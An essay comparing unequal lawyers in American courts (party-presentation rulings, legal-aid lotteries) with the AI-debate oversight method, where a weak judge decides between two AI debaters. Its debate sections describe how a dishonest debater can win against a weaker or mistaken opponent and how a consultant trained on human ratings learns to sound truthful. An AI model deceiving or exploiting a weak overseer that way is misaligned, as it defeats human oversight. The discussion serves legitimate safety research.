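# When one side argues badly: unequal lawyers in court and unequal debaters in AI oversight

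## Why courts and AI debate both depend on the advocates

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States decide cases mainly on what the two sides present. The lawyers look for evidence, choose their arguments and attack each other's, and a judge or jury picks between them. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have worked on a similar arrangement called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person or a less capable AI system decides which argued better. In both settings the judge usually knows less about the matter than the advocates do, so a side that argues badly, or never turns up, can lose a case it should have won.

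*Unifund CCR, LLC v. Francois*, a debt case from North Carolina, is a small example. Unifund asked for a default judgment, which a court can enter when the defendant does not respond. Because the defendant was absent, nobody argued that the claim was too old to bring. The trial judge raised the problem unprompted and refused to give judgment. Unifund appealed and won. According to the case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the appeal court held that the age of a claim is a defence that defendants give up if they do not plead it, and that the trial judge was wrong to raise it for an absent defendant. The trial judge thought the claim's age was enough to end the case, but it had no effect because the defendant, the only person entitled to raise it, had not done so.

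### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

The appeal court was applying what lawyers call adversarial procedure. Opposing parties define the dispute, investigate the facts and argue the case, while a mainly passive judge keeps the contest fair. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the inquiry and gathers the evidence. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies both models to complaints in online communities. Its review of the legal literature places Germany and France closer to the inquisitorial model and the United States and the United Kingdom closer to the adversarial one, though no country has a pure system. The paper also reports that people tend to see adversarial procedure as fairer, while inquisitorial procedure focuses more directly on finding the truth, and that how well either works depends heavily on local rules.

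*Does It Matter Who Objects?*, an American law review article, says the adversarial model "privatizes responsibility for the facts and law". American courts have made this a rule, called the party-presentation principle. A court decides the issues the parties raise, based on the arguments and evidence they bring.

In *Air Canada v Secretary of State for Trade*, a 1983 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Wilberforce said that in a contest between two litigants the court's task is to do justice between them, and that "there is no higher or additional duty to ascertain some independent truth." He accepted that a court must sometimes give a decision it knows does not rest on the whole truth because someone has withheld evidence, occasionally the party it would have helped. He thought the court had still done justice if its decision followed the law and the available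 evidence. That standard may be acceptable for a court, since part of its job is to end disputes, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether an AI system's answer is correct.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem in training. One way to teach an AI system what people want is to have people judge its behaviour, and this works even for things that people cannot do themselves, provided they recognise success when they see it (a simulated robot doing a backflip, say). It breaks down when an answer is too complicated to judge, or has a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but the criticism may have flaws of its own, and so on. Debate lets that exchange run between two systems that can both follow it, until they reach a statement that the person can check. The simplest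 version goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner.
5. The winner gets the reward. The game is zero-sum, so each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge is a weak judge, meaning a human or AI less capable at the task than the debaters. After training, the debates are no longer needed, because the opening answers should by then be good.

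The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to one checkable fact, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or Alaskan summers. The hope is that, when both debaters are strong, this one line is good evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, the traveller would have gone to Alaska because of a passport problem that could have been solved.

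All of this depends on the central assumption of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that lying in a debate is harder than exposing a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues thought the assumption had to be tested separately for each kind of question and judge.

Part of their case for it was an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. Let H be a judge that works quickly and outputs 1 for "yes". Alone, the judge can answer only the easy questions. With one advocate, who supplies an argument x, the judge can answer any question q for which "yes" means

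∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, some argument exists which passes the judge's check. These are problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. An opponent who may reply with y changes the condition to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

so that Alice needs an argument that survives every possible reply. With more rounds the formula grows, and when the number of rounds can rise polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE (those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory), which includes perfect play in many board games of limited length.

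When an advocate is bad, the weak point is the symbol ∀, which means "for every reply." It describes the actual exchange only if Bob finds the best reply. If he misses it, Alice wins with an argument that reply would have defeated, and the judge's check gives the same result as it would for a sound argument.

Another of the paper's examples shows this. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below about a trillion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about forty rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do addition and check that number. But Bob has to pick a false half every time. One wrong choice can move the debate to a range that Alice counted correctly, where Alice can tell the truth to the end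 and win with a false total.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six random non-black pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one right and one wrong, and took turns revealing six pixels in total, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% without debate to 85.2% with it. If the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels dropped to 74.4%.

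Both players in that experiment used the same search method and had the same access to the judge, so the result concerns debate between equals. The paper, *AI safety via debate*, says explicitly that debate relies on debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. It suggests using the same model on both sides. The Law Association of New Zealand similarly describes adversarial procedure as fairest when the lawyers are evenly matched, because opposing lawyers often exploit each other's mistakes.

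OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the paper *AI safety via debate* compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The paper itself recommends studying when legal argument reaches the truth and when it fails to. It also notes that a defence lawyer cannot decide halfway through that the prosecution is right, whereas the debaters in the original proposal choose what to argue and may even agree. Experimenters often remove that freedom by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The "honest" debater is then the one with the correct answer, whatever it believes or intends.

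### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

To measure what the second debater adds, researchers compare debate with a condition that has only one expert. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call this condition consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge gets the same question and the same two answers as in a debate, but talks to a single expert, the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant to the correct answer half of the time and to the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, which gives the judge as much argument and quoted evidence per round as in a debate.

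Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a deliberately harsh baseline, the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a system whose raters cannot tell true from false learns to sound truthful. They point out that a real assistant may well be right more than half of the time, so accuracy under consultancy does not estimate how often people can trust such an assistant. Consultancy does resemble the debt hearing, with one advocate, no opponent, and a judge who has to raise all the doubts. But unlike the judge in a consultancy, the North Carolina judge was not free to act on those doubts.

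### Five ways for the sides to be unequal

Unequal advocacy is a loose term for several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The plainest inequality between advocates is for one side to have none. Human Rights Watch (2016) found that most people sued by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect on them, cannot or do not mount an effective defence, and that many courts then rule for the company while asking for little or no evidence. Some of those suits could never have succeeded against a competent opponent. Chris Albin-Lackey, who wrote the report, sat in on hearings in Philadelphia and four states. He told Human Rights Watch that many courts take neutrality to mean sitting back and letting the parties argue, even though defendants often do not know that the company bears the burden of proof.

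Other litigants have a lawyer who spends too little effort or money. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), a murder case, the only physical evidence was six bullets and a revolver. According to Justia's summary, the defence lawyer had $1,000 for an expert to challenge this evidence, found only one person willing to testify, and did not think this person had the necessary expertise. The prosecutor discredited the witness and the jury convicted. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion records that the trial judge had invited the lawyer to request more money, but the lawyer never did, and that the limit the judge had in mind was not the law at the time.

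Less skill is a separate problem, although the same client can face both. Arizona tried Barry Jones for the murder of a four-year-old girl. According to Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Shinn v. Martinez Ramirez* (2022), Jones's trial lawyer did not make even a cursory investigation, so the jury heard none of the medical evidence that could have shown the girl was injured when she was not in Jones's care. The trial judge sentenced Jones to death. His next lawyer lacked the qualifications Arizona normally requires in capital cases, asked for an investigator under the wrong provision, did not get one, and never raised the first lawyer's failure. The majority held that federal courts could not consider the missing evidence, because the second lawyer's mistakes counted as Jones's own. The nearest equivalent in AI debate is a weaker model debating a stronger one.

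Even an able and hard-working advocate may have less access to evidence than the other side. In *Air Canada* the government wanted to withhold documents on public interest grounds. The majority ruled that a party who wants the court to inspect such documents must first show that they are likely to give substantial support to that party's own case, which is hard to do without having read them. AI debate has a simpler version of the same problem. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody reveals the coin.

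Finally, a true position can be harder to argue than a false one. In the digit experiment, the liar did especially well when claiming that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player could not show one. A human judge's existing beliefs can create a similar obstacle. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may never change the judge's mind.

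*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines this problem theoretically. When debaters argue over the solution to a set of equations, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate because it is easy to see who won, but this is not assured when they argue over which of two immigration policies does more good. Matching the debaters in skill does not help here, because the disadvantage comes from the position and falls on whoever defends it.

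### Winning and being right

Researchers can measure different things in the two fields, which complicates any comparison. Legal studies mostly count who won. In *Junk Justice*, Holland (2014) analysed 4,400 suits by debt buyers and found that the vast majority of consumers lost by default. Public Justice, a legal advocacy organisation, reports on a study of 4,400 such cases in Maryland, in which 85% of consumers did not respond and the companies won 73% of those cases. Against the 2% of consumers who had hired a lawyer, the companies obtained a judgment only 15% of the time.

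That is a huge gap, but we can't tell from it how many of these people owed the money. Some of those who stayed away may have owed every dollar, and some of those with lawyers may have owed it too but won because the company could not prove it. People with a good defence may also be more likely to hire a lawyer. Later evidence only occasionally offers a check, and even then the result can be unclear. Jones left prison in 2023 after prosecutors said that a medical re-examination did not support a finding that he had caused the girl's death. But The Independent's *Arizona man on death row for 29 years is released* reports that he was freed under a deal in which he pleaded guilty to second-degree murder.

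Debate experiments usually use questions whose answers the experimenters already know, so they can measure accuracy directly. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. They scored persuasion and accuracy separately. A debater's score is log₂ p, where p is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge's score is log₂ p* − 0.05t, where p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. If the judge finishes 80% sure of the wrong answer, the debater who argued for it scores −0.32, close to the maximum of zero. The honest debater scores −2.32, and so does the judge, minus any penalty for prolonging the debate.

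Courts have no equivalent of p*. The experiments have it only because someone has already read the story, but Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions that no human can answer unaided.

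## Supreme Court rulings that hold judges to the parties' arguments

The North Carolina debt case was decided under state law, but federal judges work under a similar restriction, the party-presentation principle, which the U.S. Supreme Court has begun to enforce. Appeal judges used to be able to choose whether to follow it. Pohlman (2022), in *The Sineneng-Smith Doctrine*, found that before 2020 neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had overturned a decision for breaching the principle. The Supreme Court has since done so at least three times, in 2020, 2025 and 2026. It also decided a case in 2008 under a narrower rule based on the same idea.

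### Greenlaw and Sineneng-Smith

A jury found Michael Greenlaw guilty of seven drug and firearms offences, and the trial judge sentenced him to 442 months in prison. The sentence was too short, because the law required at least 25 years for the second of his two firearms convictions and the judge gave ten. Government lawyers objected at the time but did not appeal. Greenlaw did, arguing that the sentence was too long. The Eighth Circuit, a regional appeals court below the Supreme Court, rejected all his arguments and then told the trial court to add the missing 15 years. Neither side had asked for this, and the government had mentioned the mistake only to rebut Greenlaw's complaint.

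In *Greenlaw v. United States*, the Supreme Court set the increase aside under the cross-appeal rule, which bars an appeals court from changing a judgment to benefit a side that has not appealed. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Congress had left the decision to seek a longer sentence to senior Justice Department officials. She added that defendants would appeal at their peril if judges could lengthen a sentence without warning. The majority accepted that the original sentence was plainly unlawful but let it stand. It had a precedent from 1865, when the winners of an award complained that it was too small. The Court saw that they were entitled to nothing but left the award alone because their opponent had not appealed.

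Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in California. She charged clients more than $6,000 each for applications she knew could not get them lawful residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging foreigners to enter or stay in the country illegally. On appeal she argued that the law did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, it violated her own constitutional rights, including free speech.

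After hearing the appeal, the Ninth Circuit invited three outside organisations to make a different argument, that the law was overbroad. A law is overbroad if it prohibits so much legitimate speech by other people that a court should strike it down altogether. At a new hearing, the organisations had 20 minutes to speak and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had 10. Her lawyer adopted their argument, and the Ninth Circuit struck down the law.

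The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Ginsburg called the principle "supple, not ironclad" and allowed that a court may sometimes take a modest initiative. But Sineneng-Smith's competent lawyers had presented one case, and the appeals court had replaced it with another. The justices did not decide whether the law was overbroad until three years later, after a different defendant had raised the argument. As Eric Miller (2023) recounts in *Judge Silberman, Party Presentation, and the Non-Court Court*, the Ninth Circuit, on which he sits, again found the law overbroad, and the Supreme Court reversed, rejecting the argument the appeals judges had given Sineneng-Smith.

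### Clark v. Sweeney

Jeremiah Sweeney's case began with a quarrel between neighbours in Maryland over stolen marijuana. According to prosecution witnesses, Sweeney opened fire, missed his targets and killed a bystander about 75 yards away. The trial was about whether he could have been the shooter, given his location and the angle of the wound. One juror went to look at the scene on his own. When he told the other jurors, they reported him, and the two sides agreed to dismiss him and continue with eleven. Rory Little writes in *Party presentation*, a column for the legal news site SCOTUSblog, that the judge did not ask the remaining jurors what they had heard, and Sweeney's lawyer did not suggest it. The eleven jurors convicted Sweeney, and he received life plus 30 years.

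Sweeney argued in the state courts that his lawyer should have asked to question the whole jury. He lost, then made the same claim in federal court in a petition for habeas corpus, which prisoners use to ask a court to review whether their imprisonment is lawful. The federal trial court also rejected the claim. The Fourth Circuit then ordered a new trial by two votes to one, but on a different ground. It concluded that "extraordinary failures" by several people at the trial had together denied Sweeney an impartial jury and the chance to confront the witnesses against him. Sweeney had complained only about one omission by his lawyer, but the court also faulted the juror and the trial judge.

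Maryland petitioned the Supreme Court, and its first question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Clark v. Sweeney* page, was whether the Fourth Circuit had violated the party-presentation principle. The justices reversed in November 2025, without full briefing or a hearing and with no recorded dissent. In their short opinion, *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), they wrote that courts call balls and strikes but "don't get a turn at bat". They objected that Sweeney had never asserted the claim on which he won and that the State had never had a chance to address it.

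The Supreme Court sent the case back for a ruling on the original claim, which made a large practical difference. When a state court has already found a lawyer's work adequate, a federal court may disagree only if every fair-minded judge would accept that every reasonable lawyer would have acted differently. A claim about the jury itself would not have had to pass that test, but it might have failed because prisoners normally have to take a claim through the state courts first. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the juror's visit had influenced the other jurors.

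### Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges

The Fourth Circuit supplied a claim that Sweeney had simply not raised. In *Margolin*, the same court acted on a point that a party had expressly conceded.

In October 2021 the agency that runs the U.S. immigration courts began requiring immigration judges to get a supervisor's approval before making public speeches about their official duties. The judges' association sued in a federal trial court, alleging that the requirement violated its members' constitutional rights. But the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 sends most workplace complaints by federal employees to two administrative bodies, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Special Counsel, instead of the trial courts. The association accepted that the Act did this, as Supreme Court precedent had established, and argued only that the Act did not cover claims like its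 own.

The trial court disagreed and dismissed the suit. The Fourth Circuit also thought the Act covered the claims. On the parties' arguments, that should have ended the matter. But the President had removed the Special Counsel and two members of the Board, and the Board lacked the quorum it needed to operate. The Fourth Circuit wondered whether Congress would have wanted to send employees into such a system, so it returned the case to the trial court to find out how the system was working. Neither party had suggested this, and the Fourth Circuit had not asked for briefs on it.

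In *Margolin v. NAIJ* (May 2026), the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit, again without a hearing. The association had argued that the Act did not channel its own claims to the Board. The Fourth Circuit had expanded this into a theory that the Act might not channel anyone's claims there under current conditions, and had given neither side a chance to address it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, wrote separately that the theory was also wrong, because only Congress can change a statute and removing officials does not alter its meaning.

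In *Margolin*, the association's lawyers gave up a point on which binding precedent was against them and used their time on one they might have won, so bad advocacy does not explain the case.

### The case for a passive judge

The main argument for the principle is neutrality. Miller asks whether a court that makes arguments for the parties will do so equally for both, or mostly for the side it sympathises with. The public may find it hard to tell, because judges do not always disclose which issues in an opinion they developed themselves.

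A separate concern is giving the other side a chance to answer. The majority in *Greenlaw* pointed out that if Greenlaw had known he risked another 15 years, he could have changed his arguments or tried to agree with the government that both would drop their appeals. Replies also help the court. Justice Alito, who dissented, did not doubt that briefs from opposing sides improve appeal judges' decisions.

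A lawyer may overlook an argument, but parties also control their own case and may leave an argument out on purpose. Miller's example is a dispute from the early 1990s over a 1916 law that let banks in small towns sell insurance. A trade association of insurance agents wanted the courts to read the law narrowly, and expressly declined to argue that it no longer existed. Miller thinks the association saw a narrow victory as its best chance and did not want to attract the Supreme Court's attention. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, raised the question anyway and held that Congress had repealed the law in 1918, apparently by accident. Judge Laurence Silberman dissented. Because no party had questioned whether the law existed, he was willing to apply it even though it might not. The Supreme Court later ruled that the law was still in force.

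The *Greenlaw* majority quoted another judge as saying that lawyers almost always know far more about their cases than the judge does. AI debate has the same gap in knowledge, so a judge's own idea of what a debater should have argued also deserves some suspicion. The parties' control over their own cases matters much less in AI debate, because the person who asked the question has a stake in the answer and the debaters have no case of their own.

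### The critics' case

Little objects that *Clark* treats the principle as decisive without citing a statute or constitutional provision for it. He notes that the Constitution extends federal judicial power to all cases arising under federal law, with no exception for points the lawyers missed. One of the two opinions *Clark* cites in support concerned limits on prisoners' lawsuits and contributed only the baseball metaphor. Pohlman, writing in 2022, looked for a better legal basis and was not persuaded by the obvious candidates, due process and the Supreme Court's authority over lower courts. He suggested that the rule might be a background practice older than the Constitution, or might belong only to the law of overbreadth. He expected courts to confine it to constitutional questions or to overbreadth alone, but *Margolin* applied it in a case about how to read an employment statute.

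Critics also complain that the Supreme Court itself does not follow the principle. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the government's brief noted the Ninth Circuit's departure from normal practice only in passing and did not offer it as a reason to reverse. Miller observes that the justices did what they were criticising by deciding the case on that ground. They attached a list of recent cases in which they had requested extra briefs or appointed outside lawyers, and said that none resembled what the Ninth Circuit had done.

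The Harvard Law Review's *Perttu v. Richards*, an essay on a 2025 prison case, gives older examples, including *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Dollree Mapp's lawyers challenged her conviction for possessing obscene material mainly as a violation of free speech. The Supreme Court instead used the case to bar illegally seized evidence from state trials, which meant overruling a precedent that her lawyer had expressly declined to attack. The only support for overruling it was a three-sentence paragraph in a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union, which was not a party.

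A month after *Clark*, the justices heard a dispute over sending the National Guard to Chicago, *Trump v. Illinois*. They told the parties to file short briefs on the meaning of "regular forces" in the relevant law, then ruled against the administration on that basis. Haley Proctor notes in *Text, history, and party presentation* that Illinois had at one point rejected the argument with which it won. Justice Alito dissented, citing *Clark*. Little, in *January's criminal law arguments*, contrasts this with Alito's position in *Greenlaw*, where he had wanted to trust appeals courts to correct errors unprompted. Little suspects that Alito's view depends on who benefits, since judicial initiative hurt a criminal defendant in *Greenlaw* and helped one in *Clark*. That may be so, but the error in *Greenlaw* was obvious to everyone, while the Fourth Circuit in *Clark* had built a claim that nobody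 had tested.

The Harvard Law Review essay has a more general explanation. Courts settle disputes and declare what the law is, and a strict rule suits only the first job. Supreme Court decisions bind the whole country, so the justices have more reason to get the law right whatever the parties do. This might justify a looser rule for the Supreme Court, but the Court's opinions in these cases do not include that argument.

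The most serious criticism is that legal errors survive when a lawyer misses them. Amanda Frost (2009), in *The Limits of Advocacy*, argues that judges must raise overlooked claims and arguments, because a ruling based on an incomplete account of the law misleads everyone who later has to follow it. She adds that the judge must not act as an advocate and that the parties must be able to argue the new question. Proctor also worries that poor presentation produces poor precedents, but she would prefer that courts be more willing to revisit decisions that turn out to be wrong.

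Frost's argument is strongest where a ruling will govern other people. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a contrasting case in which a plaintiff might be entitled to a royalty for unauthorized use of their intellectual property but does not ask for one. A court that withholds the royalty does not set a general rule about royalties, so the mistake harms only the plaintiff.

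That is still a loss to the plaintiff, and Little is more concerned about people in that position. Trial judges see unequal lawyers and unequal resources every day, he writes, and an argument may be missing because someone failed to think of it. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court assumed that the parties had competent counsel. Sweeney complained that his trial counsel had not been competent, yet the Court held him to the way he and his later lawyers had framed that complaint.

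### When a court may raise a point itself

The principle has never been absolute. American courts recognise several situations in which a judge may, and sometimes must, raise something unprompted:

- A federal court must check that it has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the type of case, even if both sides say that it does. Judge Silberman had a standing offer of lunch for any law clerk who found a defect in jurisdiction that the parties had missed. Related doctrines let courts ask, for example, whether a lawsuit is a sham between parties who are not really opposed.
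- Under the plain-error rule, a federal court hearing a criminal case may consider an obvious error that affects substantial rights although nobody pointed it out. After *Greenlaw*, an appeals court cannot use this rule to lengthen a sentence when the government has not appealed.
- Some appeals courts will also step in to prevent a miscarriage of justice or to decide a question of great public concern.
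- A court may correct a party's evident miscalculation of a time limit, unless the party has knowingly given up the point. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Day v. McDonough* (2006), a federal case. The North Carolina judge had no comparable power to help the absent debtor.
- Courts may reinterpret the filings of people without lawyers, so that a wrong label does not sink a good claim.
- On an issue that the parties have raised, judges may work out the correct reading of the law for themselves, using precedents or dictionaries that neither side cited.
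- A court may ask for further briefs on a question it has noticed, or appoint an outside lawyer to defend a ruling that neither party supports. The Supreme Court did the latter in *Greenlaw*, where the government agreed with Greenlaw that the Eighth Circuit had been wrong.

*Margolin* was a dispute about jurisdiction, but the Supreme Court did not discuss that exception. A likely reason is that the exception exists to stop courts from exceeding their powers, whereas the Fourth Circuit was looking for a way to keep the case in court.

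### Raising a point and letting the parties answer it

Miller separates two objections to an active judge that critics often combine: that the losing side had no chance to respond, and that finding arguments is not a judge's job. The court can answer the first objection, but not the second, by asking for more briefs. The cases differ on these two points.

| Case | Who raised the point | Chance to answer before the ruling | Result in the Supreme Court |
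|---|---|---|---|
| *Independent Insurance Agents* (1993) | D.C. Circuit | Yes, in further briefs | Raising it was allowed, but the D.C. Circuit's answer was wrong |
| *Greenlaw* (2008) | Eighth Circuit | No | Set aside |
| *Sineneng-Smith* (2020) | Ninth Circuit | Yes, in a secondary role | Set aside |
| *Clark* (2025) | Fourth Circuit | No | Reversed |
| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | Supreme Court | Yes, in short briefs | The point decided the case |
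| *Margolin* (2026) | Fourth Circuit | No | Reversed |

Nobody had a chance to respond in *Clark* or *Margolin*, so those rulings do not settle whether the Fourth Circuit's decisions would have stood if it had asked for briefs. Even Little thinks the Fourth Circuit should have heard from Maryland before ordering a new trial. *Sineneng-Smith* shows that a chance to reply is not always enough, although the Ninth Circuit had gone unusually far by giving outsiders the main role. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, had asked the parties themselves whether the law they were arguing about existed.

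Short proceedings make it harder for judges to decide whether to stick to the parties' arguments. *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court*, an article by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, points out that *Clark* and *Trump v. Illinois* both lacked full briefing and argument. With less time, the parties are more likely to miss something important, but the judges also have less guidance if they go beyond what the parties wrote.

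*Greenlaw* is the clearest case in which giving the defendant a chance to reply would not have removed the Court's objection. The majority was concerned about more than surprise, because the government was entitled to ask for the extra 15 years and had chosen not to. Alito's arguments addressed only the surprise. He said that some errors are so plain that nothing the defendant said could change the result, and that the court could ask for argument where it might help.

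## Randomised trials of having a lawyer in civil cases

In *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court held the parties to their own arguments on the assumption that they had competent lawyers. Many people in American civil cases have no lawyer. Poor defendants facing serious criminal charges have a right to a free one, but people in disputes over evictions, debts or unemployment benefits generally do not. Researchers have tried dozens of times to measure how much difference a lawyer would make to these people, mostly with a method that cannot answer the question.

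### Why lawyers' clients make a bad comparison

Studies of whether lawyers help usually use court files to compare the success rates of people with and without lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed this research and trusted almost none of its conclusions about cause and effect.

Their main complaint is that people with lawyers differ from people without them in ways that would affect the result anyway. A lawyer paid only from a client's winnings looks for cases that are likely to win. Free services usually have more applicants than they can help, so they also select cases. The U.S. Board of Immigration Appeals, for example, reported on a project that picked the most promising appeals for free representation, and credited the representation with those appeals' better results. Clients also select themselves, since someone who keeps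 phoning until a lawyer agrees to help is probably also good at finding documents and persuading witnesses to come.

The bias can also make lawyers look harmful. Seven studies of American juvenile courts found that children with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or removed from home, even after the researchers adjusted for things like the offence and the child's record. The lawyers probably did not cause this. Greiner and Pattanayak think that judges often decided early which children they would probably lock up, and appointed lawyers for those children because the law required it. Adjusting for the offence does not remove this bias, because a judge may also have heard from a teacher or a probation officer, and researchers have no record of that.

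Many studies also count only cases that reached a hearing. Lawyers can affect which cases those are, because they may settle a case beforehand, persuade a client with a weak case to give up, or make sure that the client attends.

These errors can be large. A 2006 study of unemployment appeals in the Boston area estimated that representation raised the chance of winning by 19 to 24 percentage points among claimants who attended their hearings. Two years later, Greiner and Pattanayak began a randomised trial in the same region and appeals system. They found a difference of about 5 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

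### An offer of a lawyer and an actual lawyer

A legal aid office with too many applicants can use a lottery to decide who is offered a lawyer. Those who get an offer and those who don't are then alike on average in everything else, including things that court files don't record, such as persistence and the strength of their cases.

The lottery can only assign offers, because nobody can ethically force a person to accept a lawyer or stop someone who loses from finding one elsewhere. So the basic comparison is between everyone who drew an offer and everyone who did not, whatever they did next. Greiner and Pattanayak rejected requests from some readers of their drafts to compare the people who ended up with lawyers against those who didn't, because this would bring back the original problem. The losers who found another lawyer were probably what Greiner and Pattanayak call "Go-Getters", and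 nobody can tell which of the winners would have done the same.

The two effects are connected. Let r₁ be the share of people with an offer who end up with a lawyer, and r₀ the share of people without an offer who do. If an offer affects the result only by changing who has a lawyer, and never puts anyone off getting one, then

effect of an offer = (r₁ − r₀) × effect of representation,

where the last term is the average effect on people who had a lawyer only because of the offer. Suppose that a lawyer raises such a person's chance of winning by 20 points. If 90% of the people with offers have lawyers and 40% of the others do too, the trial will show a difference of only 10 points.

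A legal aid office deciding how to spend its money needs to know the effect of offering people a lawyer. The effect of actually having a lawyer is harder to measure, but it is closer to how much worse a party does without one.

### Unemployment appeals in Boston

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which law students run under the supervision of qualified staff, represents people in appeals over unemployment benefits. In these appeals, a claimant who was refused benefits, or an employer who objects to paying for them, gets a fresh hearing before an administrative judge. Between 2008 and 2010, Greiner and Pattanayak ran a lottery among 207 claimants who had phoned the Bureau for help. The Bureau offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the phone numbers of other free services. More than 90% of the claimants who received an offer ended up with a representative, compared with about 39%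 of the others.

Claimants offered representation won 76% of the time, and those without an offer won 72%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to +16 points, or from −6 to +9 after adjusting for the claimants' backgrounds. Greiner and Pattanayak put the odds against a true gain of 15 points or more at about nineteen to one. The offer lengthened the average time from first interview to decision from 37 days to 53. About a third of the Bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits at first, and they probably waited longer for their money.

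This is decent evidence that the Bureau's offers did not change many results, but much weaker evidence about the effect of representation itself. The offer raised the share of claimants with a representative by about 51 percentage points. By the formula above, a 5-point effect of the offer therefore implies that representation had an effect of about 10 points, with a range from about −12 to +31. Greiner and Pattanayak's more careful estimate ran from −14 to +23, and they called it useless. With ranges this wide, claimants without a representative may have lost a good deal or nothing at all by going without one.

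A lawyer might matter little here because the procedure is partly adversarial and partly inquisitorial. An official collects documents and questions both sides before the appeal starts. At the hearing, the judge questions each witness first, and the rule against second-hand evidence does not apply. Most of the relevant facts therefore get on record even if the claimant doesn't know what to ask.

Claimants without an offer were also unusually successful. They won 65% of the appeals they had brought themselves, compared with 47% for Massachusetts as a whole, and 83% of those their employer had brought, compared with 75% statewide. The comparison is rough because the statewide figures include other kinds of disputes. People who find the Bureau's number and get through its telephone interview may be more able to manage alone, and Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that this explains a substantial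 part of the result.

They also mention that some people might win alone but lose with a lawyer, because a judge who would question witnesses for an unrepresented claimant may leave the questioning to a lawyer. They have no evidence that this happened in Boston, but if it did, the lawyer was partly replacing help that the judge would have given.

### Three eviction trials

Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then evaluated two pilot projects in different parts of Massachusetts for people facing eviction. Most of these people were tenants, and a few were former owners still living in homes a lender had repossessed.

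One project was in a District Court, which hears many kinds of cases. It covered 129 cases in 2010 and 2011, according to *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. All the tenants could attend a two- to three-hour class where lawyers helped them fill in their answer to the landlord's claim and their requests for evidence. Some were then offered, by lottery, full representation by an experienced lawyer, while almost all of the others went on alone. Of the tenants offered full representation, 66% kept their homes, compared with 38% of the others. They also came out ahead by an average of 9.4 months' rent, measured against what the landlord said they owed, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

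The second project was in a specialist Housing Court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes a lottery that offered full representation to 85 of 184 people. All 184 had first attended a class or met one of the lawyers. The other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day" if their case reached court. This lawyer met them in the corridor, spent 10 to 25 minutes learning about the case, and then bargained with the landlord for them or went with them to mediation, but did not file motions or speak for them before the judge.

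Tenants with an offer received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, while those without an offer received at most about 1.7 hours. Yet 33% of tenants with an offer kept their homes, compared with 34% of those without, and the average saving was 1.8 months' rent with an offer and 1.6 without. The researchers had also hoped that early offers would keep disputes out of court. Among disputes that had not yet become lawsuits, half reached court when the tenant had an offer, compared with 60% when the tenant did not, but there were too few disputes to rule out chance.

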